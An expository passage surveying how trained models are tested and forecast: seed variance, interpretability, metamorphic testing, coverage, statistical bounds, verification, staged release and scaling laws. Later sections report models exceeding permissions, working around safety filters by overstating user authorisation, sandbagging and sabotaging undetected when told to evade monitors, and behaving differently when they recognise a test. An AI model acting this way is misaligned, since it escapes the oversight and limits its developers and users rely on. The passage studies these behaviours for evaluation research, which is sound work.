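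Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how such variation can mislead someone who trains only one model of each size. They trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that generally failed. The chance of success rose gradually with size, but a single run at each size could make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

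Safety behaviour also varies. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that a safety-trained model's pretraining run affects which harmful requests it fails to refuse much more than its pretraining data does. Fine-tuning can change safety in a predictable direction but by an unpredictable amount. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made every model tested substantially more harmful, but that one small model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

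The seed can affect an ordinary benchmark score too, even in a fairly large model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks changing the training data for a model of about 35 billion parameters that they wanted to reason in Greek. They then retrained one version three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every change in score they had been trying to explain was smaller than that range. They calculated that they would have needed about 11 runs of each version to detect even the largest effect reliably.

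Three runs are too few to estimate how often the low score would recur. But they show how an engineer can attribute an effect of the seed to a new dataset, and so misunderstand how training works. All three models reasoned in Greek throughout, so the seed did not affect everything. A single run would have been enough to get that result, but an engineer would have needed repeated runs to know it was reliable.

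### Missing information and missing understanding

Underspecification does not directly support the diagnosis. The genetic experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows why seeing how each model reached its answers would not necessarily let engineers choose the one that relied on the right features.

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up weighted genetic variants. Many variants occur together so often that practitioners keep one from each cluster and drop the others. Researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by keeping different variants, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants outside that group. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was only 0.135. A standard method of choosing variants did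 slightly better than random choices on the British participants and no better on the others.

Each of these scores is a linear model, so a researcher can see exactly which variants it includes and how much weight each one has. She still cannot tell which score will work best in another population, because the British data lack the necessary information. Two variants may be interchangeable in those data even if only one of them affects the eye, just as one feature could substitute for another in the earlier linear regression.

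The epidemic model is just as transparent, but in this case understanding the model helps. An epidemiologist who sees a fitted infectious period of 20 days can reject it if she knows that patients recover in 5 days. She can also see from the equation that measuring how long patients remain infectious would show which fit is right, while collecting more early case counts would not. She needs a fact from outside the training data, and she knows which fact to look for because she understands the model.

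Other evidence also points to missing information. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, supplies training data from several sources and an extra validation set from other sources. When two datasets with naturally noisier tests were excluded, the average standard deviation was 2.6 per cent on shifted data and 2.0 per cent on familiar data, a much smaller gap than that seen elsewhere. The paper suggests that the richer data may be the reason but does not isolate their effect.

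Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of relevant training data. They replaced part of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with random values and continued its training from 80 seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored almost zero. When the share exceeded 20 per cent, all 80 runs learned the format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it consistently with the 10 per cent mixture, although it also went through the data five times instead of twice. The outcome therefore depends on the model and training procedure as well as the data.

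Missing information is usually a better explanation than weak understanding for why several models fit the data equally well, but weak understanding helps to explain why engineers don't know which information is missing or which of the possible models they have. For a large network, they have no equivalent of the epidemic equation from which to work out what to measure. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements and testing for them, but engineers first have to think of those requirements.

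### Predicting behaviour from inside a network

Inspecting a network's internal computations on familiar inputs might make up for some of the missing tests if it helped predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Knowing the weights clearly helps in one theoretical case. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random while training adjusts only the second. Two large networks of this kind with different random weights have the same expected error on familiar inputs. But someone who knows one network's weights can calculate a small, constant change to the inputs that triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's. A held-out test would not reveal this weakness. Because the calculation finds a worst case, it does not show how often such a change would occur by accident.

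In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable. Every acceptable training string was properly nested, like "(())", and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The training data contained no strings like ")(", on which the two rules give different answers because the numbers are equal but the closing bracket comes first.

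All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Most of the others fell between these results. Eighteen networks judged the new strings by their first bracket, although they did not follow this rule on the training data, where it would have done badly. Sometimes changing only the starting weights or the order of the data changed the score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

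The researchers then examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much weight each position in the input gets. Using only familiar strings, they looked for heads that distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

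It is fairer to compare this with what an engineer could predict without looking inside the network. Li and colleagues measured how often each method would rank a network that followed the nesting rule higher than one that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from the attention heads scored 0.85, but predictions from settings such as the number of layers scored 0.95. On networks with a combination of settings left out of the fitting, predictions from settings fell to 0.54 and those from the heads to 0.73. Inspection was therefore most useful when the engineer had no experience of similar networks.

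Settings don't help distinguish networks that differ only in their seed, and the study includes 79 of these. The networks had to turn statements into questions, but their training examples did not show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the main one. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct verb to move is the main auxiliary, "does". The presence of a head that focused on the main verb predicted the correct rule with a score of 0.76. Of the networks with that head, 76 per cent usually followed the rule, compared with about two thirds of all the networks, as the published figures imply. The head was informative, but it would be unwise for an engineer to approve a model because it had one.

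A feature can be useful for predicting a network's behavior without showing how the network works. In the bracket experiment, the researchers flattened the attention so that every earlier position counted equally. Networks with one kind of nesting-related head then became better at rejecting the new strings, so the attention pattern had been hurting their performance. An engineer who tried to improve such a network by strengthening the pattern would probably have made it worse. Engineers need a causal account to repair a model, even if a correlation is enough to predict what it will do.

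A simpler way to discover which rule a bracket network has learned is to give it ")(" and look at the answer. Inspecting the network is more useful when nobody has thought of the right test. But the researchers had to suspect that nesting mattered before they could look for heads that track it. They avoided this with a predictor based on 15 general attention statistics, which did slightly better than the heads (0.88, or 0.75 on unfamiliar settings). However, they had to fit it using other networks whose behaviour on badly nested strings they already knew.

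Li and colleagues expect the analysis to be harder in larger models, where individual heads matter less and researchers may not know which rules to compare. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) expresses hope that inspection will help predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, but it also calls finding such failures a significant challenge for current methods.

Knowing how a model was trained is sometimes more useful than inspecting it or running the usual tests again. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compares six versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model that differed only in about the last 1 per cent of their pretraining data. After identical fine-tuning, the versions scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then trained them further on the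 same examples of preferred answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the version whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the version whose pretraining ended with discussions of unsafe answers. A developer would have had no reason to prefer either version based on the earlier test scores, but might have guessed the difference from the training record.

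## What tests of a model's outputs can establish

A stress test can separate two models with equal held-out scores only if the tester can tell which answers are right. The method used to tell is called a test oracle. For a program that sorts lists, the oracle can be a few lines of code that check that the result is in order. Testers of trained models usually rely on labels supplied by people, which can be expensive or hard to get right. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

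Language models have made this problem worse. Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable* that developers once had to collect labelled data to train a model, but those who build on a ready-made model usually have no labelled data, even for testing. A contract can also have many acceptable summaries, so a tester can't just compare the model's summary with a stored one. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives this open-endedness as a reason traditional testing methods are of limited use.

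### Testing without the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between several outputs when nobody knows what any one of them should be. Suppose f(x) is the steering angle that a driving network chooses for a picture x of the road, and d(x) is the same picture made slightly darker. The road has not moved, so the two angles should be nearly equal:

|f(d(x)) − f(x)| ≤ 5°

If the network steers 12° to the left for the original image and 8° to the right for the darker copy, the angles differ by 20° and the test fails. The tester has found a fault without knowing the correct angle. Pei and colleagues found a similar failure in a network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. It turned left for one picture but, for a slightly darker version, turned right into the guardrail.

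A tester can apply the same relation to any number of unlabelled pictures. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that tests language models this way. It runs pairs of related inputs and lists the pairs whose outputs break the expected relation. The earlier contrastive test with the walking doctor uses the same idea.

Passing such a test shows that a model is consistent, but not that it is correct. A network that steered 8° to the right for every picture would pass. A failure can also be a false alarm, particularly with language. A test that expects synonyms to preserve a review's sentiment can wrongly fail a model, because changing "a cheap thriller" to "an inexpensive thriller" removes the insult. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,267 test executions on three models. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found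 that about 60 per cent were real faults.

Pei and colleagues checked a model's outputs against those of other models. If one driving network turns left where several others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This method needs no labels, but it can't detect a mistake that all the networks make, and someone still has to decide which network is wrong.

The oracle problem gives little support to the claim that weak understanding of trained models causes testing problems, because the engineer lacks a specification. Even if she understood every neuron in the driving network, she would still need to know where the car should go. The relation between the light and dark pictures came from knowledge of roads, and she could have written it down before anyone trained the network.

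### Why code coverage has no settled counterpart

Even with a perfect oracle, a tester has to decide when she has tested enough. For written programs, she can measure code coverage, the share of statements or branches that her tests have run. If no test has run a tax calculator's branch for incomes above £100,000, the coverage report will show the gap.

This doesn't work for a neural network, because almost every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

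neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage can depend heavily on the threshold t, which the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same activity counts as 67 per cent coverage when t is 0 and 17 per cent when t is 0.75.

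Pei and colleagues motivate the measure with a network that distinguishes faces from cars. Suppose it has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and it mistakes a clown for a car because both are active together. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a clown, but neuron coverage wouldn't necessarily reveal the omission. A photograph of an ordinary face would activate the nose neuron and a photograph of a red car would activate the red neuron, so the measure would count both as covered. For this reason, some later measures count combinations of neurons.

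Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, found thousands of errors in 15 networks. But it searched for inputs that both raised coverage and made similar networks disagree, so its success did not show that coverage was responsible. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that faults found this way were more likely due to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

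Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a term to two standard methods of making adversarial examples, so that the methods also raised neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of faults found, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural.

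*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a replication, was slightly more favorable to neuron coverage. Retraining networks on tests that raised coverage made them no better than retraining on tests that didn't, and methods guided by the network's gradients found more failures. But retraining on the gradient-based failures did not repair the failures that the coverage-driven tool had found. This was still true when Yang and colleagues restricted the tool to simple changes, such as slightly altering pixel values, although an earlier study had suggested that the tool's ability to rotate and blur pictures was the reason.

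Researchers have tried to improve the measure by replacing the threshold with something more sensitive. A leading proposal from 2023, called NLC, uses the variance of neurons' outputs and the covariance between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC lacks properties that testers expect of code coverage. For example, adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

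Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a bug covers less code than a thorough set of tests that exposes none, and nobody concludes that coverage is useless. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge evidence that code coverage is a poor guide to fault detection. The objection is a fair defence of coverage as a record of what testers have tried, but it gives engineers less reason to spend effort measuring it.

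The question was still open when Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and found no consensus even on how to evaluate coverage measures. Evidence on language models has since been mostly discouraging. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made small changes to 5,000 correctly classified texts. Some changes left the model's answer the same, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow", and others made it wrong, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne". Both kinds of change raised coverage, but those that caused errors raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average. Coverage was better at measuring variety, which it tracked in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model type. The models tested were older ones, including BERT and Llama 2.

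*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more favourable result. Its method used neurons' activity to distinguish ordinary requests from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, with 93.61 per cent accuracy. This can help testers catch a known type of attack, but it doesn't show whether they have missed an unknown one.

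The lack of a good coverage measure is better evidence than the oracle problem that weak understanding of trained models causes testing problems. Branches in a tax calculator correspond to cases that its programmer treated differently, so tests that skip a branch miss a case. Engineers don't know which patterns of activity in a network correspond to different cases, so when they measure coverage by counting neurons above a threshold, they are guessing that this count reflects the cases tested. If they could identify those patterns, they might be able to build a more useful measure.

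Code coverage also remains useful for the ordinary code around a model. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that in Rasa, a widely used system for building chatbots, 57.1 per cent of the code inside the components only processed data. After planting artificial bugs, the researchers found that many bugs in this code might be detectable only by conventional test cases, not by measuring the models' performance on test data.

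### What a clean test run proves

Without a way to tell which inputs a model treats alike, a tester can still draw inputs at random and use statistics. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate compatible with a clean run, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

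A model with a failure rate above about 0.03 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. But a rate of 0.03 per cent would still mean about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To rule out a rate above one failure in 100 million uses with the same confidence, a tester would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

A tester of the tax calculator needs far fewer tests. She can read in the code that one formula applies to every income between two thresholds, so a test in the middle and one at each end tell her a good deal about the whole range. She can generalise from these few tests because she understands the code, whereas the statistical bound assumes no knowledge of how the model works.

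The bound is also easy to misuse. If the 10,000 tests are 100 rewordings each of 100 questions, they are not independent, and the tester learns much less than she would from 10,000 independent tests. She also learns much less if she keeps adjusting the model until it passes a fixed set of tests, because she has then selected the model for passing them.

Above all, the tests must come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose a medical chatbot passes 10,000 tests in English, but 1 per cent of the questions it receives in use are in Portuguese, and it gives dangerous answers to one in ten of those. In 100 million uses it will fail 100,000 times, more than three times as often as the bound allows. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applies only to questions in English.

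OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model faced with a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent. This is a large improvement, but how low the true rate must be depends on the number of trials. For example, 100 trials without a failure would only rule out rates above about 3 per cent. The tasks were also chosen to provoke the behaviour, not to represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

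### Guarantees that need little understanding

Some methods can establish more than a clean test run does, without requiring anyone to know how the model works. They are the strongest argument that engineers can develop and test models without understanding them.

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer wants that probability to be 90 per cent and has 99 labelled pictures of dogs and cats that she did not use in training. She gives each picture a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct animal, so a higher score means a worse prediction. She then takes the 90th smallest score, which might be 0.7. For a new picture, she includes in the set every animal whose score would be 0.7 or less, meaning that the network gives it a probability of at least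 0.3. If the network gives "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, the set contains only "cat", but if it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both.

In general, if C(X) is the set for a new input X, Y is the correct answer and α is the error rate she will accept,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the labelled examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how good it is. A useless network that always gave both animals a probability of 0.5 would satisfy the guarantee by always answering "dog or cat".

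The guarantee is an average over all inputs. If nine tenths of the pictures show dogs and the rest show cats, the sets could contain the right answer for 94.4 per cent of dogs and only 50 per cent of cats and reach 90 per cent overall. An engineer can calibrate each group separately, but she has to know which groups matter and have labelled examples of each. Distribution shift also breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Extensions of the method can correct for some shifts if she knows or can estimate how the inputs have changed. For a chatbot, she would also need a way to score whether a free-form answer is acceptable, which is the oracle problem again.

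Formal verification doesn't rely on sampling. It uses the network's weights to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. A common property is local robustness, which means that no change to a picture smaller than some limit ε per pixel will change the network's answer:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixels i, class(x′) = class(x)

A very small network shows how such a proof works and why it can come to require a lot of computation. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), another computes b = max(0, x − 1), and the output is a − b. The engineer wants to prove that the output is never negative when x is between 0 and 2. Since a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, simple bounds put the output between −1 and 2, which doesn't rule out a negative value. But she can split the range at 1, where the second neuron switches on. From 0 to 1, b is 0 and a is at least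 0, so the output is not negative. From 1 to 2, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the output is again not negative, which completes the proof.

With n neurons that could each be on or off, there may be as many as 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks of 300 neurons designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It proved, for example, that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise that there is no conflict. Later tools have proved local robustness for some image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly for pixel changes too small to notice.

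Verification requires access to every weight but not knowledge of what any weight means. Collision avoidance is therefore a counterexample to any claim that engineers must understand a network before they can trust it. Verification worked there because the network had five inputs with physical meanings, such as distance and speed, and aviation experts could state exactly what it must not do. Nobody can define "every picture of a cat" as a range of pixel values. Local robustness is a substitute, but it covers only small changes to particular pictures, and a network that confidently calls a cat a dog can satisfy it. Large language models have billions of parameters, and requirements such as "do not flatter the user" are hard to state as numerical conditions.

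### Staged release and monitoring

Because testing will miss some faults, a developer can also use a staged release to try to catch them before they affect many people. A few people use the model first, and the developer watches for problems before letting in more. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million uses. A run of 10,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, while an early release with a million uses has about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once. A full release with 100 million uses would produce it about 100 times. The inputs in an early release also come from real users, so they are more likely than test inputs to resemble real use.

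The largest developers now do this in several stages. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to limited internal use before giving more of its staff access. It then released the model to some organisations, and to paying users over the following days. According to the system card, OpenAI also monitors every external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos.

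Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored. Testing alone might not have revealed behaviour this rare, but a rate of 0.01 per cent would still mean 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs. The reported rate also includes only the cases that the monitoring detected.

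Monitoring depends on a person or another model detecting bad outputs. In the GPT-4o episode, users in the early trial seemed to like the flattering version, which gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead with the release. Early users may also differ from later ones, and attackers may need weeks to find a weakness. Staged release works best when a fault appears quickly and the developer can undo the damage, and is much less useful when a fault would be disastrous the first time it occurred.

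Some models can also make monitoring harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. A lack of alarms is therefore weaker evidence of safe behavior for this model than for a less capable one. In OpenAI's other tests, where it was not told to evade monitors, the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

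### Models that recognise a test

These inferences all assume that a model behaves the same way in testing and in use. This may not be true of a language model that can detect when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. For example, *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply to safety researchers that it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening".

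Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real. In 10,000 tests, it will mistake about 1,000 for real use and misbehave in about 10 of them, a measured rate of 0.1 per cent. If it always recognises real use as real, its rate there will be 1 per cent, ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind will make the tester more confident in the wrong rate. Tests can also overstate the rate, since a model may behave worse in a test because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

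This differs from ordinary distribution shift, where the tester can try to make her tests resemble real use more closely. Here the problem depends on how well the model can spot the remaining differences, and models are getting better at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models to classify them. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

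Such scores depend partly on how researchers collect the records. In a study by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, every model tended to judge conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations with other models, so the choice of conversations could change which models seemed most aware. Their benchmark also measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It does not show that the model would consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

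Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model's outputs describe the situation as a test significantly more often than earlier models' outputs did. OpenAI tracks how often GPT-6 Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and separately flags cases where it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment results show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model's outputs so often described the situation as a test.

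Counting such statements gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that did not write out their reasoning said less than 1 per cent of the time that they were being tested, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of it.

Tests built from real work tasks give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, although a simulation may contain clues of its own. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model.

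Another response is to change the model's internal activity. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe several studies in which researchers found directions in that activity associated with recognising a test. Strengthening or removing these directions changed how the models behaved on safety tests, which is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than the models' own statements about it. It also supports the view that weak understanding of models causes testing problems, because a tester who could reliably switch off a model's awareness would learn something she could not learn from any number of ordinary tests. But she would first need to know that she had switched off awareness and not something else. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that such measurements can confuse recognition of a test with the format of the prompt. In that case, she might remove the model's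 response to a multiple-choice layout while leaving its ability to recognise tests intact.

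## What can be predicted about a training run

Training a leading language model can cost millions of dollars in computing power, and engineers cannot test the model before training it. Developers therefore want to know beforehand how good the model will be, which settings to use and whether the run is likely to fail. They can forecast aggregate quantities well, such as the average loss over a large body of text, but their forecasts of particular skills, such as solving school mathematics problems, are much less reliable.

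### The scaling law for loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this over many tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that the average loss falls along simple curves as models grow and train for longer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) popularised the most widely used version:

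L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two losses shrink as N and D grow. Developers estimate all five constants by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their final losses.

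They mainly use the law to decide how to divide computing power between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, known as FLOPs. Suppose the fit gives E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,200 and a = b = 1/3. A model with 1 billion parameters and 27 billion training tokens then has a predicted loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. If the developer gets 64 times as much computing power and uses it all for a larger model, the predicted loss falls to 1.7 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.2. Making the model and the dataset each 8 times as large instead lowers it to 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1. Even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of 2.1 if it were trained on only the original 27 billion tokens.

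For a budget of C operations, loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both N and D should grow with the square root of the budget. The 2022 paper's fit implied that about 40 billion parameters would have been best for the computing power DeepMind spent on Gopher, which has 280 billion.

The 2020 paper recommended increasing parameters much faster than data, so developers trained several early large models on too little text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that later work traced the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune each size of model. Their own experiments suggest that tuning matters most. They fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying how many settings they tried at each size. With 4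 settings per size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer who tunes her small models badly can therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for the effect of size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also tried to find a formula for how settings affect the loss at different sizes, but did not consistently succeed.

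A careful fit to smaller training runs can accurately predict the loss of a much larger one. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, publicly forecast the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi suite before training it. According to the documentation for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a smaller model in the suite, the forecast was accurate to within 0.2 per cent and needed 300 times less computing power than the run itself.

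The law is empirical, and nobody has explained it. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can reliably predict its exponents from the data and the network's design. Weak understanding therefore doesn't prevent accurate forecasts of loss, which is evidence against the broadest form of the diagnosis, but it makes the law's limits harder to identify. For example, the formula implies that a larger model is always better for a fixed amount of data, but a model that is far too large can memorise its training text and do worse on new text.

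### Forecasts from the beginning of a run

Once training has begun, a developer can also extrapolate from the run itself. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first 20 per cent of each. The forecasters included 11 language models, which also saw each run's settings, description and code. A score of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than assuming the curve will stay where it is. On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, but the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 without any information about the experiment. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored only 0.13.

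Knowing how a model will be trained is more useful for predicting its final loss when the early loss curve gives little indication of it. Zhao, Li and colleagues trained 72 small language models, some with a code change that froze part of the network later in the run. The change had no effect during the first 20 per cent of the run, the only part of the loss curve available for prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of each run and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs where one run had the change and the other did not. Choosing the run with the lower loss at the 20 per cent point was right in 46 per cent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the loss rose by 0.116.

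This resembles the comparison between better- and worse-informed teams that would test the diagnosis, and the better-informed forecasters were clearly more accurate. But every pair involved the same code change, freezing part of a network, and it is fairly easy to guess that this will hurt performance. For pairs that differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end of training, Claude Opus 5 was right 73 per cent of the time.

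In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves fell by 39 per cent when it was also given complete curves from three similar runs. Giving models a programming environment and more time helped little. A laboratory that keeps good records of its old runs may therefore forecast new ones better, even if it has no theory to explain the old ones.

### From loss to benchmark scores

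Knowing a model's future loss isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. Scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the others got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to forecast or showed no trend.

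The proportion depends partly on how researchers set up the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered a different number of answer choices. One study found no trend on a reading test because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 per cent describes the practice of the time rather than a permanent limit, since Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods may remove some of these difficulties.

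Later work has been more successful, at least over short distances. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from the computing power C used in training:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as 0. For example, if ten times as much computing power halves the left side, a score of 25 per cent will rise to 50 per cent after one tenfold increase and 71 per cent after a second. On 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as those in the fit. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method needs models that already perform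 better than chance.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts scores without assuming a formula. It learned from public models how scores tend to develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve. Such forecasts help a developer plan, but they don't explain why a skill stops improving or what would make it improve again.

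A good forecast of an average can hide differences between groups. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0 on American English and from 3.2 to 2.6 on another variety. The average improves, but the gap between the two varieties grows from 0.2 to 0.6. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) proposes fitting a separate law to such gaps, to distinguish the initial difference from the difference in how fast each group improves.

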